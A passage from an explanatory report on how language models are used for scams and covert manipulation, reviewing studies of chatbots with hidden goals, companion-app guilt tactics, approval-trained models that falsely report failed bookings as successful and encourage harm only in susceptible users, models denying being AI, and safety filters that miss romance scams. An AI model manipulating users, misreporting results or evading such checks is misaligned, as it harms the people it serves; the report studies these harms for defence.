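The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. It misses victims who never found out that a model had written the messages, and the FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. The label would also cover a complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from "AI trading", even if people had written every word of the scam. Complaints about cloned voices and faked celebrity videos count as well, so the figures are not specific to language models.

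The report also lists each complaint under only one crime type, so a romance that ends in a fake investment may be counted as investment fraud. The $929 million for romance fraud is therefore not an estimate of losses from romance-baiting. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone accounted for $7.2 billion, but the report doesn't show how much of that began with a friendship or romance. Similarly, a phishing email that leads to a larger theft may be counted under another crime type.

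The FBI did not record AI as a separate label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine yet. Romance losses among people aged 60 and over rose by 50% in 2025, from $389 million to $584 million, but this is weak evidence of AI's effect because the same age group's losses from all crimes rose by 59%.

Changes in how people report crimes, or how officials classify them, can also greatly affect the numbers. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while complaints from all ages fell from about 300,000 to 191,561. A real seventeenfold increase among older people is hard to reconcile with that fall. AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out that many victims never complain, so the true losses are probably much higher than those reported.

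Even a perfect record of where criminals used AI would not show how much more money they made because of it. Suppose a scam compound steals $100 million in one year, starts using ChatGPT in every conversation and steals $110 million the next. If nothing else changed, AI was involved in all $110 million but caused only $10 million of it. If the victims who mentioned AI had lost $2 million, the official figure would be $2 million. The FBI's shares of 2% to 7% count losses where victims mentioned AI, and the 34 insiders' accounts of daily use describe AI's involvement, so neither measures how much AI added to the losses.

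### What a model adds to a fraud

A language model can give an attacker better-tailored messages, fluent writing in any language, the ability to continue a conversation indefinitely, and low costs. The evidence is stronger for some of these advantages than for others, and their importance differs between phishing and romance scams.

The best evidence for tailoring comes from phishing, where it raised real clicks from 3.9% to 10.0%. Tailoring probably explains little of the AI's success in the week-long experiment. Both partners had similar false identities and followed the same general plan, and neither needed a detailed profile of the participant to begin. Any tailoring they did was based mostly on what the participant told them.

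Fluency seems to add nothing for someone who already writes well, judging by the equal click rates for generic emails. It should help a worker in Cambodia writing to someone in Italian much more. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that models let them reach people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. None of these studies measured how many more people this deceives, though comparing messages that workers wrote in a second language with translated versions would be a fairly easy test.

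The AI may have won much of the participants' trust by being patient. They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". A model doesn't get tired or bored, so it can show the same interest in the hundredth message as in the first. The experiment can't separate the effect of this attentiveness from that of conversational skill, because people who enjoyed talking to the AI also gave it more chances to win their trust.

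Low cost matters most in phishing. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write to them by hand, while their AI did the same work for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of a tailored email at about three cents. The comparison below combines the two studies and assumes a human writer costs $20 an hour.

| 1,000 tailored emails | Cost | Clicks | Cost per click |
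| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by people | $11,300 | 242 | $47 |
| Written by a model | $30 | 100 | $0.30 |

The model's emails are less than half as effective, but each click costs about 150 times less. An attacker targeting one particular person would still do better to write the email himself, but using the model makes sense if any victim will do. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this work, estimates that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

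In romance-baiting, the insiders said that workers cost less than models, because the compounds pay their trafficked workers so little. That could change as models get cheaper or as police raids make large compounds harder to run. For now, models are more likely to help the compounds by letting each worker handle more conversations. If the 260 or so people in the Myanmar division each managed twice as many, about twice as many targets would reach the final stage. The senior staff who run that stage would then become the bottleneck, so the money stolen would probably not double unless the division trained more of them or trusted a model to take over.

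## Chatbots whose operators have a hidden goal

Suppose a woman asks the chatbot in a budgeting app how to pay off her credit card. She types in her income, her debts and the date of her next payment, because she can't get useful advice without them. The operator earns a commission on one expensive loan and has secretly instructed the chatbot to steer people towards it.

Most of what the chatbot tells her about budgeting may well be true, which gives her a reason to trust the rest. Most of the evidence on how far an operator can exploit that trust comes from experiments in which researchers act as the operator.

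### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest of these, nine studies with 10,101 people (3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India). The studies covered public policy, finance and health. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

Each person began by giving a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a measure such as police use of live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. They then learned more about the choice in one of three ways:

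- Explicit steering: the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Hidden goal alone: the chatbot had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent information or deceive.
- Information cards: people turned over cards with one-sided arguments and did not talk to a chatbot.

After at least five exchanges with the chatbot, or after reading the cards, people gave their view again. A belief "flipped" if the person crossed the midpoint to the side the chatbot or cards favoured. It "strengthened" if someone who was already on that side, or undecided, moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

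Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would act. They invited participants to sign a petition or consult an adviser, then gave them a chance to donate, invest or spend part of a bonus payment. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal alone | Explicit steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
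| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25†) | 15% (1.25†) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16†) | 20% (1.20†) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
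| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79†) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04†) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05†) | 21% (1.07†) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02†) | 11% (1.16†) |

The numbers in brackets are odds ratios compared with the cards, and † marks differences that could be due to chance. For example, with the hidden goal alone, 314 people flipped their investment choices and 190 did not, so the odds were 1.65 to 1. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54 to 1. Dividing 1.65 by 0.54 gives the odds ratio of about 3.05.

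The chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where a chatbot given only the hidden goal strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. People also thought less of the health chatbot, rating its knowledge 2.78 out of 5 when it had only the hidden goal, compared with 4.06 in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information it was given.

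Behaviour changed less than belief. The largest behavioural change was in finance, where the share of people who invested their bonus rose from 52% to 62%. But the bonus went into whichever mix of funds the person had chosen, so this figure includes people the chatbot had failed to persuade. The rise suggests that people were more willing to invest, but doesn't show that the chatbot influenced which funds they chose.

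People continued to trust the finance chatbot while it steered them. When they were asked whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, their answers averaged 3.80 out of 5 with the hidden goal alone and 3.82 with explicit steering.

### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues calculated the odds ratios for all three countries together, so there is no separate effect size for each. They did test whether the frequency of each outcome differed between countries. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12.

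In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign up for something or give money, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

These comparisons combine the chatbot and card groups, so they do not show that the chatbot worked better in one country than in another. The results would look the same if people in one country donated more readily regardless of what they read. Comparing the chatbot's advantage over the cards in each country would separate the two explanations.

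### Why more manipulative tactics did not mean more success

In the policy studies, a language model checked the chatbot's messages for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of messages when the chatbot was explicitly told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate.

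The explicitly steered chatbot sent more than three times as many manipulative messages as the other chatbot, but this made almost no difference to the results. Across all three subjects, it did significantly better on only three of the 12 outcomes, two in health and one in finance. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two chatbots.

One possible reason is that some tactics backfire. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it blamed a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. No tactic was significantly related to what people did afterwards. However, the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so the chatbot may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting.

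Another reason may be that ordinary arguments accounted for most of the persuasion. About 70% of messages contained none of the eight tactics even under explicit steering, and factual claims seemed to matter most in the political conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

The count of tactics is also imprecise. The checking model classified 95% of clear examples correctly but agreed with human labels on only 57% of difficult ones, and errors like these can hide a real relationship. Tests with simulated users are even less reliable. When a language model played the participant, the share of manipulative messages rose to 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% with the hidden goal alone. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore badly misjudge how often its model manipulates real people.

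### Was it manipulation or ordinary persuasion?

Even the large effect in finance does not show that manipulation changed people's minds, because the outcome measures count every change of belief, whatever its cause. Someone might have moved money to the risky fund because the chatbot made her afraid of missing out, or because it answered a question about risk that the cards didn't answer.

The comparison with cards does not isolate the effect of the chatbot's hidden goal, because the chatbot also answered questions, gave more information and held people's attention for longer. Conversation alone can make a message more persuasive, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The cards were also one-sided, so the studies did not compare biased information with balanced information.

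Isolating the effect of secrecy would require two more groups using the same chatbot. For one group, the chatbot would disclose that it had been told to promote the risky fund. For the other, it would have no goal except to help. If people followed the chatbot's advice as often when it disclosed its goal as when it hid it, secrecy would not have made the advice more persuasive, though hiding the goal would still have wronged users.

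In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's own summary of the research, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The sums were small, and people could not look anything up or ask a friend.

### Steering people to the worse option

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included the helpful chatbot that the DeepMind studies lacked. Its 233 participants imagined either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario came with one best option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that probably did not exist, one over the buyer's budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription.

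People rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The chatbot either was neutral, secretly promoted one of the harmful options, or secretly promoted one using a list of established manipulation strategies.

| Decisions in which people switched | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and listed strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
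| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Giving the chatbot a hidden goal more than doubled the share of purchase decisions in which people switched to something harmful. Also giving it a list of strategies did not increase that share, but may have made people more suspicious. In the purchase group, 28.9% of people who used the chatbot with the list commented on signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden goal. Most people still found both manipulative chatbots helpful.

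The results are strong for a small experiment. Each of the six groups had about 39 people, and the main tests count each person's three decisions as if three different people had made them. But chance would rarely produce gaps of around 30 percentage points even if each person were counted only once.

Besides their goal, both manipulative chatbots had instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities, and they had each person's questionnaire scores. The experiment therefore does not show that a goal alone is enough. It also cannot show whether personality information helped the manipulation, because the neutral chatbot had the scores too. The products were imaginary and had no brand names, so a suspicious buyer could not look for reviews.

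Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, directly tested the effect of giving a chatbot personal information about its user. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as careers, privacy and relationships. In some groups the chatbot had a hidden goal that would harm the user, such as making her emotionally dependent on it, encouraging overwork or steering her towards sponsored products. In others the hidden goal was meant to help her, such as encouraging her to rest or seek support from friends. Half of the chatbots also received a profile of the user that included her personality, moral values and life goals.

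People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the groups with a hidden goal, a positive number means that their ratings moved toward that goal.

| Hidden goal | Average change without a profile | Average change with a profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful to the user | 9.70 points | 10.38 points |
| Helpful to the user | −2.77 points | −0.36 points |
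| None | 3.45 points | −0.50 points |

The profile made no significant difference, which agrees with the small effects of personalisation in political persuasion.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the gap between harmful and helpful goals may exist because many people already agreed with the helpful statements, which left little room for their ratings to rise. A person who rates the value of rest at 90 out of 100 can go up by only 10 points, while one who rates the value of constant work at 30 can go up by 70. The gap therefore may not mean that people are easier to lead astray than to help. Matching the groups on their starting beliefs would make the comparison fairer.

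In a smaller repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, beliefs moved about as much as in the original experiment, by an average of 15.8 points compared with 15.7. These averages count movement in either direction and include the chatbots with no hidden goal, so they don't show whether harmful goals were again more effective.

Shen and colleagues also found that existing methods for detecting manipulative language did not correlate well with how much people's beliefs changed. This supports the DeepMind finding that counting tactics is a poor way to estimate their effect. Language models did better at predicting the belief change directly from the conversation. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes, and giving it the user's profile did not improve them.

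### Companion apps and the goodbye message

Researchers supplied the hidden goals in all of these experiments. In companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, the goal is commercial. Many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, so their operators benefit when users stay longer.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular commercial companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In this part of the study, GPT-4o took the place of real users, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye in 1,200 conversations. The apps answered with an emotional tactic 37% of the time. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, such as a new selfie.

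Across three sets of real conversations with chatbots, users said goodbye before leaving in 11.5% to 23.2% of cases. If the 37% rate applied to all of these goodbyes, users would encounter such a tactic in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. Users said goodbye more often in longer conversations, so the most attached users would probably encounter it most often.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The effect may be smaller than that ratio suggests, because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. If a user would otherwise have sent one message after the goodbye in every four conversations, 14 times as many would be three or four messages per conversation.

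The increase came from curiosity about what the chatbot had hinted at and anger at being pressured, not from enjoyment. The anger led some people to write back. In the final experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticise it to others. Needy or coercive messages had the worst effects.

An operator that tracks only minutes of use would therefore see a success, even as its customers became more likely to leave. De Freitas and colleagues measured what the apps wrote but not what caused it. An operator might have requested guilt-inducing goodbyes, or a model might have learned them from romantic fiction or from training that rewarded long conversations.

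### Advertising based on chats

Advertising gives operators another reason to use what people tell a chatbot. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the advertisements and posts they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It said it would exclude conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics.

Using a chat to choose which advertisement to show is different from letting an advertiser influence the chatbot's advice. Suppose someone asks for help with back pain and then sees a labelled advertisement for a mattress. The advertiser has benefited from what she said, but she can tell that somebody is trying to sell her something. If the chatbot recommends the same mattress because the manufacturer paid for the recommendation, she may mistake it for impartial advice.

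Sabour and colleagues similarly argue that people expect advertisers to be biased, and the law generally requires sponsors to identify themselves, but users tend to assume that an AI adviser has no motive of its own. Their purchase experiment supports this, since only a minority of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

The evidence on labelled advertisements is weaker. No experiment described here both matched advertisements to people's real chats and measured what they bought. A company could do this by randomly showing users the same product either in a labelled box or, if they have agreed to take part in a study, within the chatbot's reply. It could then compare purchases, returns and how many people realised that the recommendation was paid for.

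### Training on approval can single out susceptible users

A chatbot can also learn to manipulate people when its operator wants only satisfied customers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). After each round of conversations, they adjusted the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. This imitates a company that trains its chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

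The model started with safety training and behaved well in most situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking system failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because users who could not see the error gave good ratings. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user seemed to want encouragement.

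Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible, meaning that those users approved of harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, and gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and appropriate answers to everyone else.

To see why training favours this, suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot and 20 of them approve only when it encourages a bad habit.

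| What the chatbot does | Approvals |
| --- | --- |
| Encourages everyone | 20 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 980 |
| Encourages the 20 and advises the rest | 1,000 |

Training that rewards approval will push the chatbot towards the last row if anything in the conversation separates the 20 from the others. In the main experiment, the users' descriptions made this easy by hinting that they were gullible or independent, but the result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. A chatbot therefore needs only some clue that correlates with approval, rather than a good general measure of gullibility, which no study has yet shown that a model can infer from a person's writing.

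Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped giving false confirmations and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

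Common tests also failed to detect the problem. After training with users of whom 2% were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language. An evaluator who talks to it as an ordinary user would see only the good advice.

The study's main weakness is that language models played the users and supplied their ratings. Real people may be less consistent, and a real chatbot might not find a clue that identifies which of them are susceptible. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also small and old compared with the models companies use now.

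Events have since shown that part of the mechanism is real. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update changed how the chatbot treated users in general, so it does not confirm that training on real ratings would single out vulnerable people.

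Since 2024, Sabour, Shen, Akbulut and their colleagues have each shown that a chatbot given a goal can move real users towards it. But they wrote the goal into the chatbot's instructions, so their experiments do not test whether a chatbot would acquire such a goal from training on approval. A study could combine the two lines of research by training a chatbot on real users' ratings of low-stakes advice, then checking whether it treated the most easily pleased users differently.

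### Intended manipulation and manipulation that comes from a metric

The operator of the budgeting app intends to steer its users, and its instructions to the chatbot would prove it. An operator that trains a chatbot to maximise approval or time spent may never have written or even imagined a manipulative message. Users can suffer the same loss in both cases, but the causes differ and have to be found and fixed in different ways.

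| | Written into the instructions | Produced by a metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | A chatbot told to push one loan | A chatbot trained on ratings that learns to report failed bookings as successful |
| Best evidence | System prompts, contracts, internal messages | Training goals, and comparisons of how the chatbot treats different users |
| Direct remedy | Remove or disclose the goal | Change what the training rewards, then test again |

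If the model learned a behavior in training, reading the system prompt would not reveal it, and deleting a sentence from the prompt would not fix it. The pattern might appear only when someone compared thousands of conversations, which usually only the operator has.

Manipulation that begins as a by-product of training can also become deliberate. Suppose training leads a companion app to send guilt-inducing goodbyes that its operator did not ask for. If the operator reads the messages, sees that they keep people online for longer, and decides to leave them in place, it has adopted the tactic.

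## Safeguards in models and at their developers

A developer has five main ways to stop people from using its model to manipulate someone. It can forbid this in its terms of use, train the model to refuse, run a safety filter over the text, ban accounts that break the rules, and test the model before release. Manipulation is hard to stop with any of these methods because much of it looks like ordinary conversation.

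### Usage rules

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from manipulating or deceiving people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and specifically ban fraud, scams and impersonation. Anthropic's policy also bans fraud and using Claude to convince someone that they are talking to a human when they are not.

Usage rules give the developer grounds for closing an account and let honest customers know what is prohibited, but people running a scam compound will agree to any terms. The developer therefore still needs a way to detect violations. This is difficult because the rules also concern a user's purpose, which often doesn't show in the text. For example, a message asking a new friend how her day went breaks the rules only if the sender is trying to win her trust in order to defraud her.

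Rules have more force against operators. An operator whose budgeting app secretly promotes one loan has a company name, a contract and customers it would lose if the developer cut it off. If the app uses the developer's servers, its system prompt passes through them every time someone opens it. A developer could search system prompts for undisclosed sales targets more easily than it could spot biased advice in a conversation about debt. That search would miss a goal the chatbot had learned from approval ratings, and developers have agreed not to keep records of some business customers' conversations.

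### Training a model to refuse

Developers train models on examples of harmful requests so that the models learn to decline similar ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists refusal training among that model's safeguards. A model can react to everything in the conversation and system prompt, but it can't tell who is asking or what they will do with the answer. The purpose is plain when someone requests a threatening message that demands payment in gift cards, but not when they request a warm reply to a friend.

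Refusal can also depend on how someone words a request. Leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a serious crime. But in August 2025, many complied when researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, asked them to persuade someone else to commit one. The researchers gave each model a harmful position to argue for and a reply from a person who disagreed, then recorded whether the model tried to change that person's mind.

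*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models in February 2026. The table covers indisputably harmful topics, such as mass murder, human trafficking and child sexual abuse.

| Developer | Model | How often it tried to persuade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost never |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Almost never |
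| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (older) | 35% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Almost always |

The two low scores show that developers can train a model to almost never do this. The rate for Google's Pro models rose and fell sharply between releases, though, so a good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for the next. A model's rate can also depend on how long it is set to reason before answering. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at either setting. All of these models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors.

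The test counts attempts to persuade because nobody could ethically measure whether such arguments work on real people. It also reveals little about fraud. The harm in these topics is obvious from the instruction alone, yet even the two cautious models refused only 15% to 20% of the time when the subject was a conspiracy theory or undermining human control of AI. A romance scammer, by contrast, needs a model that is kind, curious and consistent, and a developer could not train its model to refuse to behave that way without ruining it for nearly everyone else.

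### Models that deny being an AI

A narrower rule would require a model to disclose that it is an AI when asked. Gressel and colleagues tested whether models do this under the instructions from their week-long conversation study, which told the model to keep up a human identity. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five plain questions, such as whether it was a bot, and repeated each question 20 times per model. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. With 100 answers per model, each model's true disclosure rate under those instructions is probably below 3%.

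The models were following instructions, and some instructions of this kind are legitimate. A player may want a character in a game to stay in character, and a shop may give its assistant a human name. The important distinction is whether the person asking already knows the truth. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how its models should behave, applies this distinction by allowing Claude to play a persona but not to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The constitution is newer than the Claude model in the test, and repeating the 300 questions would be an easy way to check whether current models follow it.

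A model that always identified itself as an AI would not prevent the most common criminal use on record. Insiders mostly described workers who had ChatGPT draft or translate a reply and then sent it themselves. If a target asks whether she is talking to a bot, the worker can type "no". Requiring models to identify themselves, including through laws on chatbots, helps only when the target talks to the model directly.

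### What safety filters detect

Gressel and colleagues also tested three safety filters that large companies offer to developers who build on language models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. For ethical reasons they could not send victims' real messages to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations for each of several kinds of scam, plus 250 ordinary chats. Each romance-baiting conversation covered seven days and stopped before any demand for money. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the romance-baiting conversations for realism.

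A conversation counted as flagged if the filter objected to any message in it.

| Conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online sales scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters detected none of the romance-baiting scams. They flagged a few of these conversations, but only for harmless messages. OpenAI's filter, for example, classed a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

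OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting conversations and only one ordinary chat, but this difference is more likely due to conversation length than to the filter recognizing scams. The scam conversations ran to 30 to 50 messages a day, or roughly 280 in a week. A filter that wrongly flags one message in 1,300 would flag about 19% of conversations that long. It would flag a far smaller share of the ordinary chats if those were short.

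Llama Guard 3 did well on tax scams because their threats and urgent demands fit its category for non-violent crime. The other two filters mainly look for abusive language, so they missed even the crude scams. Romance-baiting contains neither threats nor abuse. It can consist of hundreds of messages like "Did you sleep any better?", each harmless on its own. A filter that judges one message at a time can't detect the harm in the whole conversation, in which a stranger with an invented life is preparing someone to hand over their savings.

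Gressel and colleagues propose filters that follow a conversation over days and look for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of investments. This should work better, but in many scam compounds senior staff take over from junior workers before the target invests. If the senior staff write their own messages, the developer may see the growing intimacy but not the demand for money. The filters could also flag real couples who grow close quickly and discuss their finances.

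In a fully automated scam, the attacker's instructions to the model would probably be better evidence of fraud than the conversation. An attacker who wants a model to write to strangers for weeks has to tell it who to pretend to be and what to aim for. Even if he disguises the aim, he has to include the false identity. The developer would then have to distinguish his instructions from those of people writing fiction or building games, which is difficult but easier than detecting fraud in an ordinary message, such as one about sleep.

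### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer had a filter that could recognise fraud from a whole conversation, catching 99% of frauds and wrongly flagging 1% of innocent conversations. If 100 conversations in every million were frauds, the results would look like this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
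| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, so the filter has a precision of about 1% despite a recall of 99%. Innocent conversations outnumber frauds by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces thousands of false alarms.

Real filters have the same problem. If 100 conversations in a million were tax scams, Llama Guard 3 would find about 98 of them at the rates Gressel and colleagues measured, but it would also flag about 4,000 ordinary chats. Roughly 2.4% of its flags would be correct. This estimate is loose because the 0.4% false-positive rate comes from one wrongly flagged chat out of 250.

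A filter with low precision can still be useful, but its errors limit what a developer can do with a flag. Closing accounts automatically would punish about 100 innocent people for every fraudster. If employees instead reviewed each flag for five minutes, they would spend about 8.5 hours for each fraud they found. At $20 an hour, that would cost $170, which is much less than victims of romance-baiting lose. The loss of privacy may matter more, because the reviewers would also read 9,999 innocent conversations, including some about illnesses and failing marriages.

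### Evidence from whole accounts

A developer can do much better by counting flags per account. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and the 100 frauds all come from five of those accounts.

| Flags needed before review | Fraudulent accounts found | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | About 9,100 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5 | About 50 | 9% |
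| 5 | 5 | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

One false alarm in 20 conversations is common, but if the errors are independent, the chance of five for any one innocent account is about 1 in 700,000.

The filter's errors would not be fully independent. A novelist who uses a chatbot to draft love letters might trigger the filter every time. If 50 of the innocent accounts belonged to people like that, requiring five flags would not exclude them, and precision would fall back to about 9%. An attacker can also open 20 accounts and use each for one conversation, which leaves the developer with only one conversation per account to judge.

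Links between accounts help developers detect fraud. Twenty accounts might share a payment card, or send the same invented life story to different people. OpenAI's investigation of the scam network near Poipet began with a lead from WhatsApp, which could see information that OpenAI could not, such as who was contacting whom. This kind of outside information can help more than a better filter. If a flagged conversation has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and a platform is 100 times as likely to report a fraudster's account as another account, a report raises the chance to about 50%.

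Monitoring accounts also reveals uses that no single romantic message would. The Poipet network used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines, which would look odd next to hundreds of affectionate messages. But the developer needs time to gather enough of this evidence, and a target may lose her money first. A banned attacker can also open new accounts or switch to another company's model. He loses some time and perhaps his saved conversations, so bans hinder a large, organised operation more than one person writing to a former partner.

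### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Before release, a developer can test how well a model manipulates people and decide in advance what result would require stronger safeguards. Several developers publish these decisions in risk frameworks. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

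Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can use conversations to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", with the change "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

Each part of that wording narrows the threshold. The model must change both what people believe and what they do, which excludes a chatbot that only shifts opinions. The harm must be additional to any that would happen without generative AI. It must also be severe in scale, so a model that helped ruin one person would not qualify. Because the threshold covers only outcome harm, a model could manipulate people constantly without reaching it if they came to no great harm.

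In the same version, Google DeepMind introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Fraud against individuals would fit naturally at these levels, but so far they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the risk of models escaping human control, not manipulation. The company calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. For models that reach it, the company recommends less protection against theft than for systems that can automate AI research, partly because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society can defend itself in other ways.

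### How Gemini has scored

Google DeepMind (2026) bases its release tests on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The tests' strength is that they measure effects on people instead of counting manipulative phrases. But they have the same weaknesses as the experiments, in which paid volunteers made low-stakes choices in a single sitting. The tests could easily miss a model that, like the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues, treats most people well but manipulates a susceptible 2%.

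Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro reached neither the threshold nor the alert level meant to give warning before it. The model was more effective at manipulation than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models.

Kowal and colleagues dispute how reassuring this is. They point out that the odds of reversing someone's view had more than doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the margins of error covered almost the whole chart. A result can be "not significant" because nothing changed or because the test was too small to detect a change. For example, if an old model changed 30% of people's minds and a new one changed 46%, the odds would have doubled, but a test with 50 people in each group would miss the difference about six times in ten.

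Kowal and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely the more persuasive model. The averages support this, but the margins of error are so wide that the evidence is weak. Testing more people would narrow them and would cost very little compared with training a model.

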